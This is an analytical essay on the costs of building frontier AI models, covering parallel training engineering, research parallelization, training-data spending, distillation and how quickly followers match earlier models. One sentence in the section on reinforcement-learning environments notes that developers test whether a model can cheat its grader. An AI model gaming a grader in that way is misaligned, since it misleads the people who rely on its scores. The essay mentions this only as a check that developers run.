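OpenAI started the run with known problems and fixed them along the way. Failures were frequent at first because the hardware was new and nobody yet understood its weaknesses. Tootoonchian recalled that the estimated time to completion shrank from, "let's say, two years" to something achievable. Two years seems to be a loose figure, but it is more than four times Epoch AI's longest estimate for the actual run, 165 days. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that the main training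 phase cost around $200 million, so at the initial speed it could have cost nearly $900 million on the same cluster.

One bug shows why experienced staff matter. It crashed the run only about once every hundred or thousand steps, so the team could easily have ignored it. They also had several other problems that seemed unrelated. When they voted on the most likely cause, the right answer got the fewest votes. The bug was in a simple PyTorch function for adding up numbers and appeared only in a situation most users never encounter. When an engineer fixed it, the other problems disappeared too.

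Repeating a training run is much easier than doing it the first time. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reports that Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, which originally had 284 contributors. He had some evidence for this, because OpenAI had already used methods from the GPT-4.5 project to train GPT-4o, a model of similar ability, with a much smaller team. His colleague Daniel Selsam added that just knowing something is possible makes it far easier to do.

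Paino's estimate was offhand, and it applies to people who already have OpenAI's software, working clusters and colleagues who can help when something breaks. Still, it suggests that much of the engineering effort is needed only once, to reach a new scale. OpenAI's later work on networks is an example. Tootoonchian said in 2025 that the next tenfold increase would require better fault tolerance, and that he wanted the network to handle its own faults so he wouldn't have to worry about them. A year later OpenAI had such a network, and published the specification for other companies to use.

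### Does this count as the algorithm?

In principle, parallel engineering doesn't change what a model learns. A pipeline with 16 stages should produce the same parameters as one enormous chip, apart from small rounding differences. In practice, engineers often change the model to suit the machine:

| Choice | Reason | Does it change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved pipeline in Llama 3 | less idle time | no, apart from rounding |
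| One layer fewer in the first and last pipeline stages of Llama 3 | those stages have extra work | yes |
| DualPipe in DeepSeek-V3 | hides communication | no, apart from rounding |
| 8-bit arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3 | faster multiplication | slightly |
| Each token in DeepSeek-V3 can use experts on at most four servers | less traffic between servers | yes |

The second row probably explains why the largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers. Sixteen stages of eight layers would make 128, and Meta removed two. The number most likely comes from balancing the load on the chips rather than from a discovery about language. DeepSeek's limit of four servers likewise restricts which experts can work on a token. OpenAI's engineers said that planning the model and the computing system together had influenced GPT-4.5's architecture.

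The Transformer succeeded partly because it suits parallel hardware. Vaswani and colleagues presented faster, more parallel training as one of its main advantages over recurrent networks, which have to process the tokens of a text in order. Llama 3's batch contained 2,048 texts, or 16.8 million tokens. A Transformer layer can process all of those tokens at once, while each layer of an LSTM could process only 2,048 at a time, one from each text. Meta had eight chips for every text, so most of them would have been nearly idle with an LSTM.

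Comparisons that count only operations leave out this advantage. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how many more operations an LSTM needs to match a Transformer, but on a large cluster an LSTM would also perform fewer useful operations per chip-hour than a Transformer. If its utilization were 4% instead of 40% (an invented but plausible figure), each operation would cost ten times as much. The Transformer's advantage in dollars could therefore be much larger than its advantage in FLOP.

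It makes sense to count the Transformer's parallel structure as part of the core algorithm, because it determines what the network calculates. Software that detects a broken cable is clearly engineering. Choices such as DeepSeek's limit on servers fall in between, because they are part of the recipe but nobody would have made them without knowing the hardware. People who say the algorithm is cheap usually count all of this work as engineering. That is a reasonable way to classify costs, but the price of a training run then depends on knowledge that appears in neither the 200 lines of code nor the chip bill.

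### Parallel research

A developer also has to divide up the research that precedes a training run. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever allows many researchers or AI systems to work on different parts of a problem at once and combine what they find. Trammell is writing about organizing research, but some of the same limits apply to spreading a model over chips.

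Trammell argues that a company that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many goods, but two research teams that do the same work produce the same idea twice, and the second copy adds almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can do different useful things at the same time. His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

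Standard economic models assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even if each additional researcher contributes less. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology to use them in parallel. He applies the model to a future in which AI systems do all AI research and better algorithms keep increasing their number. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it improves even more slowly, research may speed up but not keep accelerating.

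Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more in the past, and he expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share all their records. He suggests measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and seeing when they start to duplicate one another's work. His ceiling on parallel research is plausible, but its size will be unknown until someone runs this experiment.

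His argument applies most directly to today's developers when they run experiments. Each training step has to wait for the one before it, as Llama 3's 1.1 million updates did. More chips let a developer run more experiments side by side, but beyond a certain point only faster chips or better methods will shorten each one. This slightly weakens the case for scale as a barrier. A developer with ten times as many chips as its rival can test ten ideas while the rival tests one, but if each experiment depends on the result of the last, the extra chips may not help it finish the series any sooner.

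## What the training data costs

Chips and staff make up most of a frontier developer's known costs, and training data hardly appears among them. The estimates by Cottier and colleagues cover hardware, energy and staff, but not data. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai has no line for data either. If the two Chinese companies paid outside suppliers for data, the payments are probably in the "other" category, which also includes marketing and office costs. That category came to $86 million at MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025 and $48 million at Z.ai in the first half of that year.

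Data is missing mainly because developers took most of their text from the public web without paying its authors. Journalists, programmers and hobbyists had already written it for other purposes, and they or their employers bore the cost. Developers do spend money on data in four ways: collecting and filtering text, buying licences or settling lawsuits, paying people to write examples and rate answers, and buying simulated workplaces for training models.

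### Collecting and filtering

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, write that developers have historically collected most training data "for virtually no cost". Filtering takes little chip time as well. Suppose a developer wants the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3, keeps one token in ten, and scores everything with a filter of 100 million parameters. Reading a token takes two operations per parameter:

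2 × 10⁸ × 1.56×10¹⁴ ≈ 3.1×10²² FLOP

At 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, this costs about $44,000, less than a thousandth of the $62 million for the training run. Deciding what the filter should look for costs more, because the developer has to train models on the filtered text to see whether they improve. That expense, like the cost of generating synthetic data, is part of research compute and salaries.

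### Licences and settlements

Some owners of text can demand payment. Kandpal and Raffel list licensing agreements with publishers such as The Atlantic and Wiley and with platforms such as Reddit, but give no prices. The best overall figure is from OpenAI's internal forecasts. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, the company expected to spend $500 million on acquiring training data in one year (probably 2025 or 2026) and $200 million annually in later years. The forecast may include payments to contractors as well as licence fees.

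The largest known payment to authors is the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit over its downloading of pirated books. A federal judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 works. AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists four instalments, the last due in September 2027. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several parties have appealed.

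The $3,000 is a poor guide to the price of training on a book. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains that an earlier ruling in the same case allowed developers to train on books they had bought legally, but not on pirated copies. At an assumed $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought all 482,000 books for less than $10 million, plus the cost of scanning them. It paid more than 150 times as much because it had obtained pirated copies instead. Other courts may rule differently on training itself, so buying a copy may not always be enough.

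### Paid human work

For post-training, developers need examples of good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. They used to buy these from large numbers of generalists, but they increasingly want them from lawyers, doctors and researchers, whom specialist companies recruit for them.

One of these companies is Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The best figures on its business come from a financial document behind The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays them in Chinese, reports revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that, $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts.

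Mercor's own statements suggest faster growth. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* quotes its chief executive, Brendan Foody, as saying that revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion, double the rate of four months earlier. An annual rate projects recent sales over a full year, so this figure is higher than Mercor's revenue in any year so far. In November 2026 the company announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that investors had valued it at $20 billion. The announcement also describes a growing business with ordinary companies that adapt open models for their own use, so not all of the new revenue comes from frontier developers.

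Mercor also has large competitors. Scale AI, then one of the main suppliers, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Developers therefore probably spend several billion dollars a year in total on human work, though nobody has published a reliable figure.

### Reinforcement-learning environments

In reinforcement learning, the model works in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a folder of code. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, a program that scores the result. For example, the instruction might be to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the model's table with a correct one.

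Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI. Several gave a price of $200 to $2,000 per task, or $20,000 in rare cases. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace chat program, can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights make a contract four to five times as expensive.

These prices are substantial compared with the cost of the compute a model uses on the same tasks. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers use about $2,400 of compute per task. A developer that buys a $300,000 copy of Slack and 300 tasks for it at $1,000 each would spend $600,000 on data. At Mechanize's estimate, the compute for those tasks would cost $720,000, so data would make up 45% of the total.

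Tasks also become less useful as models improve, whereas developers can train one model after another on the same web page. A model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always solves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said they might discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Developers therefore have to keep buying harder tasks. They must also check that a model can't cheat the grader, which takes many rounds of testing.

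Estimates of total spending differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Nobody has confirmed that it did. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use vendors at tens of millions of dollars a year. The figures may differ partly because the discussed sum could include other kinds of environment.

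The table compares the main figures with spending on research or compute. The figure for OpenAI's research spending comes from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic's 2026 compute figure is Tom's Hardware's estimate from the company's prospectus, and it is doubled in rows that cover a full year.

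| Data expense | Amount | Basis | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, acquiring data for a year | $500 million | press report of a forecast | its $19 billion of research and development in 2025 | 3% |
| All model companies, payments to Mercor in half a year | $560 million | press report | Anthropic's $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and internal use | 9% |
| Anthropic, environments for a year | $1 billion | press report of a discussion | its $11.9 billion of such compute | 8% |
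| Anthropic, environments for a year | $50 million (assumed, for "tens of millions") | investor's estimate | the same $11.9 billion | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, book settlement | $1.5 billion, once | court-approved settlement | its $4.1 billion of research compute in 2025 | 37% |

Each of these expenses except the settlement is small compared with the cost of compute. Adding the rows would count some money twice, because Mercor and its competitors also sell environments. Developers also build many environments themselves, and that work is part of their staff costs.

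### Paying people to write it all again

Kandpal and Raffel argue that the small payments leave out the largest cost, the labor of writing the training text. They studied 64 language models from 2016 to 2024 and estimated what it would cost to hire people to write the text each was trained on. They assumed that a worker writes 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For every model, writing the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training, and for GPT-4 it would have cost 300 times as much.

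Their method is easy to repeat for the largest Llama 3 model, on the usual rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of a word:

15.6 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 11.7 trillion words

11.7 trillion words ÷ 1,800 words per hour = 6.5 billion hours

6.5 billion hours × $3.85 = $25 billion

That is about 400 times the $62 million for the training run. The work would occupy more than three million people for a year.

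The amount of text has no effect on this ratio if the model reads everything once, because each extra token adds to both the writing cost and the training cost. Writing a token costs about $0.0016. Training on it takes 6N operations, where N is the number of parameters, and at 40% utilization an operation costs about $1.4×10⁻¹⁸. That gives

ratio ≈ 0.0016 ÷ (6 × N × 1.4×10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 1.9×10¹⁴ ÷ N

Training would cost more than writing the text only for a model with over 190 trillion parameters. The formula also accounts for Kandpal and Raffel's most extreme ratio of writing cost to training cost, 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which is well above the range of 10 to 1,000 in their abstract. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the formula gives about 5,100. The ratio is high because DeepSeek's training run was cheap, not because its text was more valuable than Meta's.

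The assumed wages are very low. By the same method, writing the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. A typical novel would cost $150, a twentieth of what Anthropic is paying per pirated book.

### Why replacement cost is not a price

The $25 billion estimate for Llama 3's text is limited as evidence because nobody has to write the web again. People wrote most of it for readers, employers or their own enjoyment, and many were paid at the time. Letting one more company read a page costs the author nothing directly. Kandpal and Raffel also count the full cost of the dataset for each of the 64 models, although every developer can use the same page. If 20 developers split the cost of Llama 3's text equally, each would pay $1.25 billion.

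Developers would also use less text if they had to pay for it. Kandpal and Raffel cite research which found that a model can be trained on the same data four times with little loss in quality. Buying a quarter of the text would reduce the cost to about $6 billion. That is still 100 times the cost of Meta's chip time, and no developer would have trained such a model at that price in 2024 instead of looking for a method that needs less text.

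But the low price developers paid doesn't measure the value of the text either. Authors mostly had no chance to refuse, and developers who could take the text without asking had no reason to offer much. The licensing deals show that large owners can get paid when they can withhold their text. A real market price would therefore be between almost nothing and the replacement cost, a range too wide to settle whether data or compute costs more.

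Kandpal and Raffel's main claim is about what developers owe, hence the "should" in their title. They also consider the objection that people learn from public writing without paying its full cost, and that language models do much the same. They acknowledge that compulsory payment could leave frontier training to the richest developers, because for three of the ten companies they examined, the training text for a single model would cost more than the company's annual revenue.

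### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Data can contribute a great deal even if it costs little. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Forecasters often attribute to algorithms any improvement that compute doesn't explain, whereas Millidge would divide it between algorithms and data.

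Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says its architecture and training setup are practically identical to those of Llama 2, from 2023, yet it performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions. Millidge likens Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for the exam since birth. He also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, about $1 billion each by his account, as a sign of how much developers value data.

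Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence and calls the argument "theoretically just vibes". In his Qwen3 example, the dataset is bigger as well as better. Training on more tokens takes more compute, so compute must account for some of the difference. His exam analogy also partly weakens his argument, because if developers choose data to match the tests, the scores will exaggerate how much more capable the models have become in general.

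He proposes a better test, which is to train old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. The small 2026 experiments in which six years of better recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 did almost exactly this, and their results support him. With the recipe held fixed, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12. Both changes together cut it by a factor of only about 15, rather than the 44 expected if the gains multiplied, so the gains overlap. But the experiments tested models on fairly easy questions, and larger models may depend less on careful data selection because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

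These experiments used only public text collections, so they don't measure the effect of the expert work and environments that Millidge emphasizes. Most of those collections were selected from the same web crawl. Even the 2019 collection, with about 9 billion tokens, was large enough for the biggest runs, which need roughly 6 billion. The 12-fold gain must therefore come mainly from choosing better pages and extracting their text more cleanly.

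The main objection to Millidge's argument is that learned filters like the one Meta built for Llama 3 are algorithms, so people who improve them are doing algorithmic research by most definitions. The same goes for synthetic data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned entirely from games against itself, so its algorithm produced all of its data. Even tasks that people write for reinforcement learning were of little use to language models until researchers worked out how to train on them. Millidge concedes part of this when he calls reinforcement learning on checkable answers the primary algorithmic advance of recent years and says that it depends vitally on the datasets. Epoch AI counts better data as "algorithmic progress", a term it calls "a bit of a misnomer".

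### Moving data from one column to another

Whether the algorithm is the cheap part can depend on two choices about how to account for data. The first is whether to count a better filter as data or as an algorithm. The second is whether to price web text at what developers paid for it or at what it would cost to replace.

| Decision | Result |
|---|---|
| Count better selection of text as data | algorithms get about a third of the efficiency gain in the small experiments |
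| Count it as an algorithm | algorithms get nearly all of that gain |
| Value Llama 3's text at what Meta probably paid | data is a small part of the cost of the model |
| Value it at replacement cost | data is 99.8% of the combined cost of text and chip time |

Whether filters count as data or as part of the algorithm hardly affects the bill, because filtering takes so little chip time. Yet filtering seems to have saved more compute than six years of changes to the model and its training method. Algorithms therefore look cheap either way, but more important if filters count as part of them.

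Paid tasks are hard to classify. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments, the money could count as spending on data or as part of the cost of finding out what a model needs to practise. A newcomer can download well-filtered web text for free, but the expert tasks belong to the developers and suppliers who made them. However their cost is classified, the newcomer has to buy its own tasks, do without, or train on the outputs of a rival's model.

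## How cheaply can a known recipe be repeated?

A newcomer can learn some of what works from other developers, who publish papers, code and sometimes finished models, and sell access to models whose outputs a rival can learn from. If finding out what works is the largest expense, a follower who gets the answers for free should be able to build the same model for little more than the cost of the final training run. Reproducing an old model now costs even less than its original final run did.

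### GPT-2 for less than $100

OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000 of chip time. In January 2026 Karpathy spent $73 to train a model that scored slightly higher on CORE, a combination of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning (*Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy, 2026). The run took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and used nanochat, his program of about 1,000 lines for training small chat models. The cost fell almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

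Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data without saying how much each contributed, but a rough division is possible. The $43,000 is the price of 32 TPU units for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Karpathy calls these units chips, but $8 an hour was Google's price for a four-chip board with a peak speed of 420 trillion operations per second. At full speed, 32 such boards could have performed about 8×10²¹ operations in a week. OpenAI hasn't published what share of peak speed it achieved. If it was between 20% and 40%, GPT-2 took 1.6×10²¹ to 3.3×10²¹ FLOP, compared with 4.3×10¹⁹ for Karpathy's run.

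| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fewer operations (algorithms and data) | 38–75× |
| Cheaper operations (hardware and software) | 8–16× |
| Both together | 589× |

Algorithms and data therefore account for roughly 60% to 70% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. The table doesn't show how much each contributed, but later records give some indication. nanochat's *Leaderboard* describes what changed with each record, and RepoPilot, a site of machine-generated summaries of software projects, lists a later record of 1.65 hours.

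| Date in 2026 | Main change | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | starting point | 3.04 | $73 |
| February 2 | 8-bit arithmetic | 2.91 | $70 |
| February 5 | twice as much text per update | 2.76 | $66 |
| March 3 | a different dataset, from NVIDIA | 2.02 | $48 |
| March 9 | changes found by an automated research program | 1.80 | $43 |
| March 14 | more changes of the same kind | 1.65 | $40 |

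On a logarithmic scale, the new dataset accounts for about half of the improvement since January. Karpathy had already tried three other datasets without success. At $40, the cost is nearly 1,100 times lower than in 2019.

These prices cover a single run by someone who already knows the settings. They leave out the cost of Karpathy's experiments and what NVIDIA spent selecting the text. One run may also not be enough to match GPT-2. When Karpathy repeated the March 3 run seven times with the same settings, three of the runs scored below GPT-2.

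The resulting model is also very weak by current standards. Karpathy's guide to *nanochat* compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener. The 600-fold fall shows how cheap an old capability can become when thousands of people have had seven years to improve a public recipe. A follower who wants to compete with current models doesn't have that much time or the complete recipe.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

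DeepSeek's technical report puts the price of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The number of hours is plausible because, at Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for the model, the chips would have averaged about a third of their 16-bit peak speed.

According to the report, the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure covers only one training run, so the comparisons people made with the total budgets of American developers were misleading.

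DeepSeek's published figure of $294,000 for R1, its reasoning model, is even easier to misread, because it covers only the training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, about a twentieth of what V3 took. Someone starting from nothing would have to pay for both training runs, $5.87 million in total.

DeepSeek's total spending is much less certain, but several figures give an idea of the scale:

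| Expense | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training that turned V3 into R1 | $0.3 million |
| Final run of V3 | $5.6 million |
| Renting V3's 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 an hour | $36 million |
| Z.ai's research compute over four quarters, for comparison | $216 million |
| DeepSeek's investment in chips by early 2025, as estimated by SemiAnalysis | more than $500 million |

The last figure is an outside estimate of purchases over several years, and some of those chips served customers or DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, so dividing it by $5.6 million wouldn't give the ratio of research spending to training spending. But it shows that the price of the final run is a poor guide to what a company needs before it can do one.

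Final runs of this kind have since become more expensive, though not dramatically. Epoch AI estimates 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, and 9.7×10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April. At 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, those runs would cost about $8 million and $14 million. The V4-Pro estimate is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but by much less than the likely error.

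### Learning from a stronger model

A follower can also save money by training on the outputs of a better model, a method called distillation. The term originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Paying customers usually see only the teacher's text, so people now also use the term for training on that text.

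DeepSeek provided the clearest public demonstration when it released R1. It took existing Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba and trained them further on 800,000 examples, or around 4 billion tokens, that it had produced with R1. Epoch AI's Anson Ho compares the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, MATH, a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

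| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The gap between the students and their teacher depends on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student was within five points of its teacher on MATH but 22 points behind on GPQA, where the smallest student did little better than the 25% it would get by guessing. The other two tests suggest a much smaller saving than MATH, on which distillation appears to replace nearly all of the larger model's training.

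The extra training itself costs very little. For the 14-billion-parameter student, one pass through 4 billion tokens takes

6 × 14×10⁹ × 4×10⁹ ≈ 3.4×10²⁰ FLOP

or about $470 at the usual prices. But Alibaba had already spent an estimated 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP on training the Qwen model, nearly 5,000 times as much. That is about half of what DeepSeek spent on V3, and the student still scored lower than R1 on all three tests. Distillation was cheap in this case because somebody had paid for both a strong teacher and a well-trained student.

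Ho also cites Olmo 3, an openly developed model family that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. Ho's other example is GPT-5-mini, which probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

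Ho bases his estimate that distillation saves a factor of several, but probably not ten, on these results. He calls the evidence patchy, and one of his examples measures savings in tokens while another measures savings in parameters. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

A footnote in his essay says that the Qwen models were trained on R1's full output probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary training on examples that R1 wrote. The difference matters because a rival with only a customer's access to a model could train on what it writes.

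Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of doing this with its Claude models. It alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange was 10,000 tokens long, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guesses, the total would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used for the Qwen students. Lambert thinks that much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. It would cost $1 million at an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens.

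The accusation comes from a competitor, and outsiders can't easily check it. Some researchers look in other models' outputs for words that a teacher model uses unusually often, and one such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this kind of evidence, since he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

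Even after extensive copying of this kind, a follower would still have to obtain training environments and get reinforcement learning to work in them. Lambert points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many different environments. The leading developers can also keep their best models to themselves or limit them to selected customers, which prevents anyone without access from distilling them.

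### How quickly others reproduce a breakthrough

Followers sometimes build a similar system without the original's recipe or outputs. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was far better than any competitor, but described its design only in outline. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which follows the same general approach, and published it on the day DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's details.

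The copy was good but less accurate than AlphaFold 2. It averaged about 80% on a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Ho estimates that the academics used 1.4×10²¹ FLOP, half of what DeepMind used, but he seems to have used the V100 chip's speed without its matrix units. With them, the same 64 chips running for four weeks at 30% utilization would have performed 5.8×10²¹ FLOP, almost twice DeepMind's total. The case is therefore better evidence that ideas spread quickly than that followers need less compute.

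Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Ho also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished the work some time before it announced o1, so its real lead was longer than these intervals.

In both cases, other researchers learned from the announcement roughly which approach worked, so they could commit more people and chips to the problem with less fear of wasting them. Epoch AI's Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once someone had shown it was possible.

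One economic study of such spillovers, cited by Ho, found that when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Market value is a distant proxy for compute efficiency, as Ho admits, but the effect doesn't look large enough to replace most of a research budget.

### How fast an old level gets cheaper

Individual cases can mislead, so it helps to look at many models at once. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, examines how quickly later developers can match a level of ability that someone has already reached. This is a different question from how far better algorithms advance the frontier, because a follower can distil an existing model and knows that the goal is achievable.

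For a given score on an index of ten tests, MIRI lists the models that reached at least that score with less training compute than any earlier model that did so. It then fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time, and the slope gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed. MIRI repeats this for each level of the index, using models from 2023 to 2025.

The weighted average of the slopes corresponds to a fall of about 60-fold a year, and the median to 16-fold. Taking earlier research into account as well, MIRI estimates a fall of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At the central rate, repeating a $100 million run would cost $5 million after a year. It would cost $50 million at the low end of the interval and $500,000 at the high end.

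The interval is wide because each fitted line depends on the few models with the lowest compute, and a single estimate that is too low can set the trend. At one level of the index, the line implies that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year. An inefficient first model also makes later ones look better. At one level, the line starts with Grok 3, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level a week later with far less compute. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, so these two models don't explain the result by themselves.

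Epoch AI's index of general ability shows the same problem. Its scores and compute estimates make it possible to compare particular pairs of models:

| Earlier model | Score | Compute (FLOP) | Later model | Score | Compute (FLOP) | Months between | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | 2.1×10²⁵ | DeepSeek-V3 | 133 | 3.3×10²⁴ | 21 | 6× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142 | 3.3×10²⁵ | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 142 | 4.0×10²⁴ | 3 | 8× |
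| Grok 4 | 147 | 5×10²⁶ | Kimi K2.5 | 148 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 7 | 86× |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 6.6×10²⁵ | Kimi K2.5 | 148 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 6 | 11× |

Kimi K2.5 used 1/86 as much training compute as Grok 4 and 1/11 as much as GPT-5, although GPT-5 is slightly stronger than Grok 4. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. The reduction in compute depends heavily on how efficient the earlier developer was.

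Other weaknesses of MIRI's estimate mostly make the fall look faster than it is. Later developers can tune their models to popular tests, and some test questions end up in the training data. Reasoning models also get part of their ability from doing more computation for each answer, which doesn't count as training compute. The estimate also leaves out the compute behind any teacher model. MIRI includes distilled models on purpose, because it expects developers to keep using existing models to train new ones. That makes sense for predicting how soon others will match a model, but less so for calculating the total compute needed for the model's abilities.

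MIRI made a prediction to test the rate. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP of training. MIRI expected some model to reach 65 within a year using about 1.9×10²³ FLOP, or about $270,000 of chip time. The index's publisher has since changed its scale, and the best model in June 2026 scored only 60, so the published scores no longer show directly whether the prediction held.

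The 20-fold rate is much higher than nanochat's 2.5-fold rate, even though nanochat's includes the effect of cheaper chips. This is partly because nanochat is trained from scratch, with no teacher model or reinforcement learning before the tests. The size of the run may also matter, since small contests of this kind miss gains that grow with scale, as Gundlach notes of the NanoGPT speedrun.

### How far behind are the followers?

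The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a convenient measure of what followers can do because most come from developers with much less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 these models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, up from three months in its previous analysis.

For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. This definition is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of simulations of the measurement error. If its score has to be higher outright, the average lag is six months.

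The gap looks larger in points. It averaged 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Other measurements give a similar or longer lag:

- yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But it scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model had already reached 60.
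- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, close to the six to seven months it found for cybersecurity.
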